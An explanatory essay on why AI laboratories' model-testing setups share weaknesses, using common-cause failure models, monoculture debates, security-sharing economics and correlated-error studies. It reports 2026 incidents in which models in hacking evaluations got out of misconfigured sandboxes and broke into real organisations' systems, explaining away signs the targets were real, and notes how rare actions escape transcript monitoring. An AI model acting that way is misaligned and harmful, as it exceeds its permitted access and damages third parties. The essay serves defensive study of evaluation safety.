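# Shared weaknesses in how AI laboratories test their models, and how one laboratory's failure warns the others

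## How frontier models are tested and how a warning travels

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before a release, and often during development, these companies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations measure ordinary skill at coding or mathematics. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and the results help a company decide which safeguards to release with the model. Evaluation infrastructure means everything needed to run these tests: task environments, network controls, software, credentials, graders, logs and staff.

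AI laboratories compete, but they test their models in similar ways, hire some of the same contractors and install some of the same software, so one fault can affect several of them at once. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail through one shared cause. This happened in 2026, when one contractor's wrongly configured test environment let models from several laboratories reach the systems of real companies. The overlap is also useful, because a laboratory that finds a fault has probably found something its rivals should look for too.

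### A hacking evaluation from start to finish

Cybersecurity evaluations usually take the form of capture-the-flag exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model is given a fictional scenario and told that a piece of secret data, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method. Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines.

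Some tasks come from public benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that any laboratory can run. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, and later added CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find new software flaws. Contractors write other tasks to order. Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for leading laboratories, describes this work in unusual detail in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one of its scenarios, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers chose the fictional company's name and looked for real companies or websites that already used it, but they missed one.

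The model runs on a different machine from the one it attacks from. A program called the harness gives the model its task and reads its replies. When a reply requests a tool, such as a command line, the harness sends the command to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a harness named Inspect, which stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. AISI grades isolation on three separate scales: which tools the model may use, how hard it is to break out onto the host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strong on the first two and still have open access to the internet.

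Testers differ on that last point. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no internet connection. OpenAI (2026) describes a test environment whose only opening let models install software packages through an internal proxy. AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) records that AISI gave models open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular similarly argues that real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it can understate what a released model would let them do. The argument is strong, but the internet access that makes a test more realistic also lets a model do real damage.

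Testers usually switch off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking-related misuse in released models, so that they can measure the underlying model's full ability. This does not necessarily remove a model's safety training, and the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents still had theirs. But without the filters, safety depends more on the sandbox. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

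Irregular typically runs at least several thousand simulations before a model's deployment, across the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and delivers results in about 48 to 72 hours. Other outside testers complained of similar pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had days where they once had weeks, and they often shared one connection to the model with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the non-profit evaluator METR, attributed these conditions to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. A single run can also be long. The seven runs that Anthropic later examined for misconduct, all in environments from the same contractor, each took between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, which leaves little time to read them before the results are due.

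Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and results, but people read few of them. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample afterwards. According to Irregular, ordinary security monitoring helps little here because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and most tools flag attacks that are a legitimate part of the test. The actions that mattered occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. In 2026, Anthropic widened the search of its own records to about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, Anthropic's model, for a second reading.

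A contractor can take over at almost any point in this sequence. In the evaluations that went wrong at Anthropic, the contractor, Irregular, had built the scenario and the machines. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines did have access. Irregular controlled the connection, and apparently neither company checked that it matched the prompt. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each challenge with its customers.

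### Where two laboratories can share a weakness

Shared weaknesses can sit at five layers of this arrangement.

- Contractor: one Irregular scenario with an open internet connection served several of its customers.
- Software: AISI helped METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the sandbox plugins it uses itself, so a flaw in one plugin could reach all four.
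- Benchmark: an unsolvable task in CyberGym would distort the score of every laboratory that runs it.
- Habit of design: AISI combined open internet access with disabled classifiers, and describes both choices as common practice in the field.
- Assumption about what models can do: AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

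A laboratory can list its contractors, software and benchmarks from invoices and installation records, but it has no similar records of its habits and assumptions. No supplier can correct these for every laboratory at once. They are probably the hardest shared weaknesses to find, because a laboratory that compares itself with its peers will see that its peers do the same thing.

Sharing testing tools can be reasonable. AISI reports that Apollo Research replaced its own evaluation framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features, including secure sandboxes, that Apollo would have needed months to build. One well-maintained sandbox may well have fewer holes than four built separately, but any hole it does have affects everyone who uses it.

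When laboratories use the same test components, one laboratory's failure can also help another decide where to look. In July 2026 Anthropic checked its CyberGym records with special care because it understood that OpenAI's models had misbehaved on that benchmark. In its own account, OpenAI named a different benchmark, ExploitGym.

### Flaws, wrong settings and near misses

Either a vulnerability or a misconfiguration can open a sandbox. A vulnerability, in the narrow sense, is a flaw in a product, while a misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a product that may otherwise work as intended. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not always separate them. Its glossary of security terms lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of them broad enough to include any weakness in a system or its controls. The glossary's *misconfiguration* entry includes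 a note that NIST generally counts wrong settings as vulnerabilities, although one of its validation programmes uses *vulnerability* only for software flaws.

The narrow sense is more useful for tracing a warning, because the remedies spread in different ways. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product that stores and relays software packages. OpenAI told the vendor, which can send one patch to every customer. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. No patch exists for that, so every operator has to inspect its own settings.

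*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025 and proposed a scale with four levels. In a hacking test, a sandbox with an unnoticed internet connection is a hazard, which becomes a situation once a model starts work inside it. If the model attacks a real company and fails, that is a near miss. If it gets in and does damage, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents.

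Others define incidents differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* keeps "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger. One of the definitions in NIST's *cybersecurity incident* entry includes events that only imminently jeopardise a system. The choice of definition affects which events get reported. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside. Wei and Heim would probably call these near misses, and therefore incidents. Under the OECD's wording they look more like hazards, so a rule that required reports only of incidents could miss them.

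### Sharing, reporting and response

Organisations also use several channels for such news, and people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, runs a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities.

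Information sharing means that developers, researchers and governments keep telling one another about threats, flaws and lessons learned. It is normally voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It is usually one-way and required by law, with defined criteria for which events qualify. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it. The affected company's own staff do most of this work, often under time pressure.

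The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should share near misses and early signs of trouble mainly on a voluntary basis. It thinks overly broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from talking, especially if a remark made during voluntary sharing could trigger a legal obligation. The Forum represents companies that such duties would bind, and it said in slides for a NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its point about deterrence has independent support. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the threat of a fine deters the people whose reports the system needs. They proposed separate systems for the two purposes, which would allow both a duty to report and a protected place to talk.

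The company at fault can succeed in containing the damage, notifying the authority and briefing its peers, but the other laboratories can still file the briefing without examining their own systems.

### Six steps from a failure to a fix elsewhere

Safety researchers commonly describe learning from accidents as a chain. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, lists reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring its effect. Learning is not effective, the guidelines warn, unless an organisation completes every step. Goode, Read and colleagues (2016), in *Designing System Reforms*, found the same logic in several published models. A cycle of this kind can run entirely inside one organisation. For a lesson to cross to another, somebody has to pass it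 on and the recipient has to recognise it, which gives six steps:

1. Someone detects the failure.
2. Investigators understand its cause.
3. The organisation tells others.
4. The others see that the failure applies to them.
5. They check their own systems and repair what they find.
6. Someone verifies the repair.

A warning can stop at any stage. The organisation affected may not detect the incident. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, and the first two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A mistaken account of the cause can also lead other laboratories to check for the wrong problem. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as intended. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that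 their targets were real. A laboratory that knew only the first account had good reason to check its network settings but much less reason to test its models for that behaviour.

The order of investigation and disclosure can vary. OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July 2026, while it was still investigating, and Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days later. Waiting for a full explanation would have delayed the warning. Irregular withheld its public account until the relevant customers had published theirs.

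Recognition depends on how broadly the recipient interprets the warning. A laboratory that did not use Artifactory could have decided that OpenAI's problem did not affect it. Anthropic checked more broadly whether its models had reached the internet from any environment that should have been sealed, and found a different fault with a similar result. It did this through a retrospective review, an examination of old test records for a problem that nobody noticed at the time. Such a review can cover only the records that a laboratory has kept and thinks to include. Anthropic's first pass covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

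Verification is easy to leave out, and ESReDA lists its absence as a symptom of an organisation that fails to learn. Before every evaluation, Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm the sandbox's network settings and to have the model try to break out, under close human supervision and without internet access. The people who built or run the sandbox carry out these checks. In an outside review, someone the developer does not employ does the checking, but that reviewer still needs the developer's permission to see the evidence.

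## Theory: why separate organisations fail together and when rivals share

Engineers often protect a critical system by installing spare copies of its parts. A nuclear plant has several emergency diesel generators so that one can start if another does not. If two generators each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will fail one time in a hundred. But if the same crew services both with the same faulty procedure, they may fail together far more often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recognised the problem since its 1975 reactor safety study. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) lists shared design, manufacturer, testing and maintenance among the possible causes.

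AI laboratories share contractors and software in much the same way. But a plant needs only some of its generators to start, whereas every laboratory's sandbox has to contain the model being tested, because one laboratory's sandbox cannot make up for the failure of another's.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest tool that reliability engineers have for this is the beta-factor model. It splits the probability Q that a given part fails into a piece from faults peculiar to that part and a piece from faults that disable every copy at once:

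Q = Q(own) + Q(shared)

β = Q(shared) / Q

With β at 0, the copies fail independently. With β at 1, they always fail together and the spares are useless.

Take four laboratories, with purely illustrative numbers. Each has a 0.08 chance of a fault of its own, and there is a 0.02 chance of one shared fault that affects all four. Any given laboratory then fails with a probability of about 0.1, and β is about 0.2. All four fail if the shared fault is present or, very rarely, if four separate faults coincide:

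0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08⁴ ≈ 0.02

If four laboratories each failed independently with probability 0.1, the probability of all four failing would be 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. If a shared fault accounted for a fifth of each laboratory's risk, that probability would rise to about 0.02, which is 200 times as high.

The same fault also makes one laboratory's failure better evidence about the others. The probability that two given laboratories both fail is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08², or about 0.026. Dividing this by 0.098, the probability that the first one fails, gives about 0.27. A laboratory that learns a rival has failed should therefore raise its estimate of its own chance of failure from about 0.1 to about 0.27.

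| Illustrative probability | Separate faults only | With one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| A given laboratory fails | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| At least one of the four fails | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| All four fail | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| A second fails, given that one has | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| A third fails, given that two have | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The expected number of failing laboratories is about 0.4 in both columns. Sharing makes laboratories more likely to fail together, but slightly lowers the chance that any of them fails. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm. The chance of at least one failure matters more if a single escaped model could do enormous damage, while the chance of joint failure matters more if the main worry is that no laboratory will have a sound system when the others need help or comparison.

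The 0.27 is an average over two different cases. If investigators trace the first failure to the shared component, every other user of that component certainly has the fault. If they trace it to something local and rule out the shared fault, the figure for the others returns to 0.08. Knowing the cause therefore helps a rival much more than knowing only that a failure occurred.

NRC analysts reason in a similar way. When poor work by a plant's operator causes one component to fail, they raise the estimated probability that its duplicates will fail too. Operators have spent considerable resources contesting this, often by testing the surviving equipment successfully or pointing to small differences between its parts and the part that broke. The NRC does not lower the estimate because of a successful test, and it objects that arguments about small parts often overlook the organisational weakness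 behind the failure. A laboratory makes the operators' argument if it hears that a rival's model escaped through Artifactory and replies that it uses a different product. It may still have relied on one package proxy as its only barrier. The inference is weaker between companies than inside one plant, because separate companies have different managers.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared fault disables every component. The NRC uses the alpha-factor method, which gives separate weights to causes that disable two, three or more components. This method suits AI laboratories better, because two of them may share a benchmark while a different two share a contractor. But nuclear regulators have decades of equipment records, while AI laboratories have disclosed only a handful of incidents, too few to estimate β with confidence.

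### The case against monoculture

Security experts made a related argument about ordinary software in the early 2000s, when Windows accounted for 94 per cent of consumer client software sold in the United States. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared this to a farm with a single crop, which one blight can destroy. They argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same vulnerabilities and the worms had to guess very little about their targets. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against a flaw they all share, so Geer and colleagues called for more than one kind of system. Their publisher, a trade association, had already warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case, but the technical argument does not depend on that dispute.

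It applies to test environments, except that each laboratory's own model has to find the hole. A worm turns each infected computer into a new attacker, but nothing spreads between laboratories' sandboxes in that way. Because hacking evaluations have capable models search for holes thousands of times, several laboratories' models could well find the same one independently.

Research on hiring and lending software shows that sharing a tool can do harm even when the tool works. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled decision-makers who choose among the same candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. They proved that when everyone adopts one algorithm, the group's decisions can get worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each user alone. Independent evaluators make different mistakes, and a common algorithm removes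 that variety. The theorem does not carry over directly to laboratories, because they do not pick from a common pool of candidates, but the point about variety still applies. Even if Cybench is the best available benchmark for each laboratory, the field could learn more if some used a different one.

How much a shared component matters also depends on how people use it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022) tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more similar outcomes, so that the same people lose out everywhere. On standard fairness benchmarks, shared training data reliably had this effect. Results were mixed for shared foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks), and the method of adaptation made a significant difference. A list of the contractors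 and tools that two laboratories have in common is therefore a poor guide to β. Buying everything separately would not guarantee independence either, since experiments have found common errors in programs that separate teams wrote.

### The case for a shared component

In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. An airline standardises its aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

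Bruce Schneier, who had helped write *CyberInsecurity*, later agreed with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he still considered monoculture dangerous but found the original argument too simple. Computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which is one reason the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes expertise, and one system secured by experts is safer than two configured by less expert staff. A second system adds little variety and gives attackers another way in.

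These objections do not apply equally to AI testing. Local variation helped little in 2026, because Irregular hosted the faulty environment outside the laboratories' own firewalls. The point about expertise is stronger, since a better common sandbox would lower the individual risk of all four laboratories in the example above. Laboratories may also have few testers to choose from. 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNBC's coverage, cites Sandeep Bhimireddy, who runs the start-up Von AI and counts Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to do the most advanced security testing.

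A shared fault also needs only one repair. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said the company corrected the configuration error the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). Four laboratories with separate errors would each have had to find and fix their own. But the repair only protected future tests, and each laboratory still had to search its own records for what its models had already done.

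*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar case about hiring software, concluding that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan had also co-written the 2021 theorem. When every employer uses one algorithm, investigators can trace a bad outcome to it and correct it. This is harder with many algorithms, because the outcome depends on how they interact and even on which firm hires first. The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is the loss of independent information. They propose combining the different algorithms into one ensemble that every employer uses. The ensemble can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, although they doubt that this is always practical. Laboratories could do something equivalent by sharing a common set of tests from several unrelated contractors. That would keep some of the variety,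 but it would mean paying every contractor.

A widely used sandbox may not get more scrutiny than one with few users. Many people could notice a hole in it, but each may assume that someone else has checked. One party does the work of inspecting it and everyone benefits, a problem economists have studied in the sharing of security information.

### A model in which firms free-ride

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Firm 1 spends x₁ and would lose L₁ in a breach. Firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of what it learns, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The probability P of a breach at firm 1 falls as either x₁ or θ₂x₂ rises, with diminishing returns. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise its expected loss plus its costs:

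P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

The model sets rivalry aside. A breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other, and sharing itself costs nothing.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. If two firms would each spend 10 alone, and an outside body makes each share half of what it learns, each spends about 6.67 and gets the equivalent of 3.33 from the other. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

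In the general version of the model, sharing can raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm that receives information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the increase in its expected loss. Enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost in this model, but both firms still spend too little from society's point of view, because neither counts the benefit its spending brings to the other.

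When nobody enforces sharing, each firm does better by holding back a little more. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less and then has less knowledge to pass back, which leaves firm 1 worse off. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only stable outcome is for neither firm to share anything. Their formula also implies that a firm that receives nothing loses nothing by sharing, because it has no incoming help to lose. Firms in this model stay silent to preserve a partner's effort, and embarrassment and competition play no part.

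Gordon and colleagues describe a payment scheme that would solve the problem. Each firm would pay for its partner's actual losses and receive a fixed sum equal to the losses expected under ideal behaviour. It would then want to prevent its partner's breaches as much as its own. The scheme requires a central body that knows each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affects its risk. The paper also cites a 2002 survey on whom companies notify after a security incident. About 48 per cent of respondents told no one. Fewer than 10 per cent told an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange security warnings. These results fit the model, but fear of bad publicity could also explain them.

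### A model in which competition encourages sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put the rivalry back in. Their two firms sell similar products. Each first chooses how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then both set prices. Four things can shift a firm's demand:

- its own security investment, which attracts customers;
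- its rival's investment, which draws some of them away;
- what the rival shares, which makes customers more confident that the firm can prevent breaches;
- the risk that something the firm has shared will leak and frighten its customers.

The results are almost the reverse of the earlier ones. When one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. Larger firms share more and, more surprisingly, so do firms that compete more closely. The reason is that sharing eases price competition. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2's product becomes more attractive and firm 2 can charge more for it, so firm 1 has less need to cut its own price. The more easily customers can switch, the more both firms gain from this.

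A firm that commits before its rival shares more than it would if they chose at the same time, because it knows the rival will follow its lead. Both firms earn higher profits as a result.

All of this holds only if sharing reassures customers. If it reduces demand, neither firm shares anything. Free-riding can also return when the cost of security grows with sales. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer and lets it undercut the firm that shared. If that effect is large enough, more sharing by one firm leads the other to share less.

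The firms in this model share less when they decide for themselves than they would if an industry body chose for them, and the industry body would still choose less sharing than is best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want governments to encourage such bodies. But firms that meet to coordinate security could also coordinate prices, which would hurt customers, so Gal-Or and Ghose call for legislation that permits agreements on security sharing and forbids agreements on prices.

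### The costs of speaking first

A firm deciding whether to disclose a failure must consider more than its rival's response. It may face lawsuits over information it shared in good faith. If it tells a government agency, freedom-of-information requests could make the material public. Its reputation may suffer, and Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that some breaches cause significant falls in a company's market value. Talks with competitors carry antitrust risk. Legal protection for shared information can reduce some of these risks.

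The information may also leak. Gal-Or and Ghose recount two cases involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collects reports of security flaws. In January 2003 Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, accusing it of passing details of flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. For an AI laboratory, a full account of how an unreleased model broke out of its sandbox would also reveal to rivals what the model can do, and might give attackers a method.

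Firms also have reasons to share information. A report to a body such as CERT can persuade customers that a firm takes security seriously. According to 凤凰网科技, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told CNBC that model developers had no legal obligation to disclose test results, but that disclosing some would help them take the initiative with lawmakers and regulators.

The advantage of disclosing first probably fades quickly. Once one laboratory has named a contractor, journalists can ask the contractor's other customers whether they had the same problem, which makes it harder for them to stay silent. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all four affected laboratories in late July 2026. They still disclosed separately, with Google last, in September. Reluctance to volunteer bad news would explain the delay,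 but so would a slower investigation.

### How well the models fit AI laboratories

The free-riding result depends on the assumption that shared information replaces the recipient's own work. This is reasonable for a finished tool, such as the AISI framework that Apollo Research adopted, but it fits warnings poorly. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to do more work of its own, because the news made searching old transcripts more worthwhile.

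That difference can reverse the prediction that firms will stay silent. In a footnote, Gordon and colleagues consider information that raises the value of the recipient's own spending, a case they call unrealistic, and note that spending would then go up. By the same algebra, firm 1 gains by giving firm 2 a warning if the warning makes firm 2 work harder and firm 2 passes on part of what it finds. Laboratories should therefore be more willing to exchange warnings than costly finished defences, so long as they expect to learn something in return.

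AI laboratories have some reason to expect that rivals will share warnings in return. Both theoretical models have the firms make their choices once, but the same few laboratories test new AI models every few months. A laboratory that withholds a warning can expect the others to withhold theirs later. Because there are so few laboratories, the others also have a fair chance of noticing that it withheld one.

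The assumptions about customers are harder to judge. Gordon and colleagues assume that one firm's breach leaves the other's profits alone. An accident at one AI laboratory might instead raise its rivals' profits by sending them customers, or lower them by bringing new rules for everyone. Gal-Or and Ghose's argument depends on customers finding shared security work reassuring. That is plausible for a bank choosing a firewall supplier, but a person choosing an AI model can see very little of how its developer tests it, and may conclude from a disclosure that the whole industry is careless. If that reaction dominates, their model predicts no sharing. On costs, the more hopeful version fits better, because testing costs depend mainly on how many models a laboratory tests and hardly at all on how many customers it has.

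Neither model includes a common contractor. In both, firm 2 learns of a problem only if firm 1 reveals it. Irregular could warn its customers privately, without waiting for any of them to disclose the problem to a rival, and it did so weeks before the last public disclosure. A contractor has its own reasons to hesitate, including its reputation and its duty of confidentiality to each customer. It also has little reason to warn a laboratory that is not a customer, even one that has made the same mistake in its own sandbox.

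## Experiments: shared errors and responses to warnings

Two laboratories that share no contractor or software can still make the same mistake. Nobody has measured how often this happens in test environments, but software engineers have studied the question in ordinary programs since the 1980s through N-version programming. In this method, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg.

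### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of the method is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It used 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked alone and was told not to discuss the project. The specification described a simple anti-missile system that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

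A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

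Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. Yet in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input, and in two of those tests eight failed together.

A few such coincidences would happen by luck, so Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect. If the versions fail independently, with failure rates p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is:

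P(none) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

A similar formula gives the probability that exactly one fails, and whatever remains is the probability that two or more do:

P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one)

Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 coincidences, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog. The real count was ten times that, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

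About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved versions from both universities, so local teaching could not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other participants. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They also thought that ordinary testing might catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

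### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that in their own six-version study, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the programmers removed before acceptance.

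In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was wrong because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for that. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Against the charge of casual work, Knight and Leveson replied that their 27 programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA experiments had reported.

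The reply gives one side of the dispute, but the critics had no test of independence to counter it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led project that tested independence using 20 programs from four universities and about 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the project also rejected independence, and one of their critics had taken part in it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli later concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

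Extra versions still improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's data, where a majority vote among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. They claimed only that engineers who assumed the versions failed independently would overestimate the benefit. The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines, so the tenfold excess can't be used to estimate the figure for something as large as a test environment.

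### A repeat with AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models from several developers with five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 screening tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the failures came from the specification's test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages, written by models from several companies, made this mistake.

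Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two members of any group could outvote it. Voting removed errors that only one member made, but the common geometry error survived whenever two members shared it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

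Laboratories cannot combine their sandboxes by vote, so the nearest equivalent is a second barrier inside one laboratory. If the same engineers build both barriers on the same assumption about what a model can do, the second will add less protection than one would expect from its failure rate alone.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. They looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60 per cent of the time.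 On the second, random choice would produce agreement about 13 per cent of the time, and the models agreed 42 per cent of the time.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Together, these factors explained between a third and three-fifths of the variation in shared errors, depending on the dataset. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

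Accuracy complicates the measurement. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a similarity score:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

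A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues' version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

The cause is uncertain. Two obvious candidates are shared training data and Knight and Leveson's explanation that some questions are hard for everyone. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. But this test is rough, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for models, and vice versa.

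### When models grade tests and read transcripts

These overlaps matter for safety testing because laboratories increasingly use models to grade answers and to search transcripts. A grader that shares a mistake with the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

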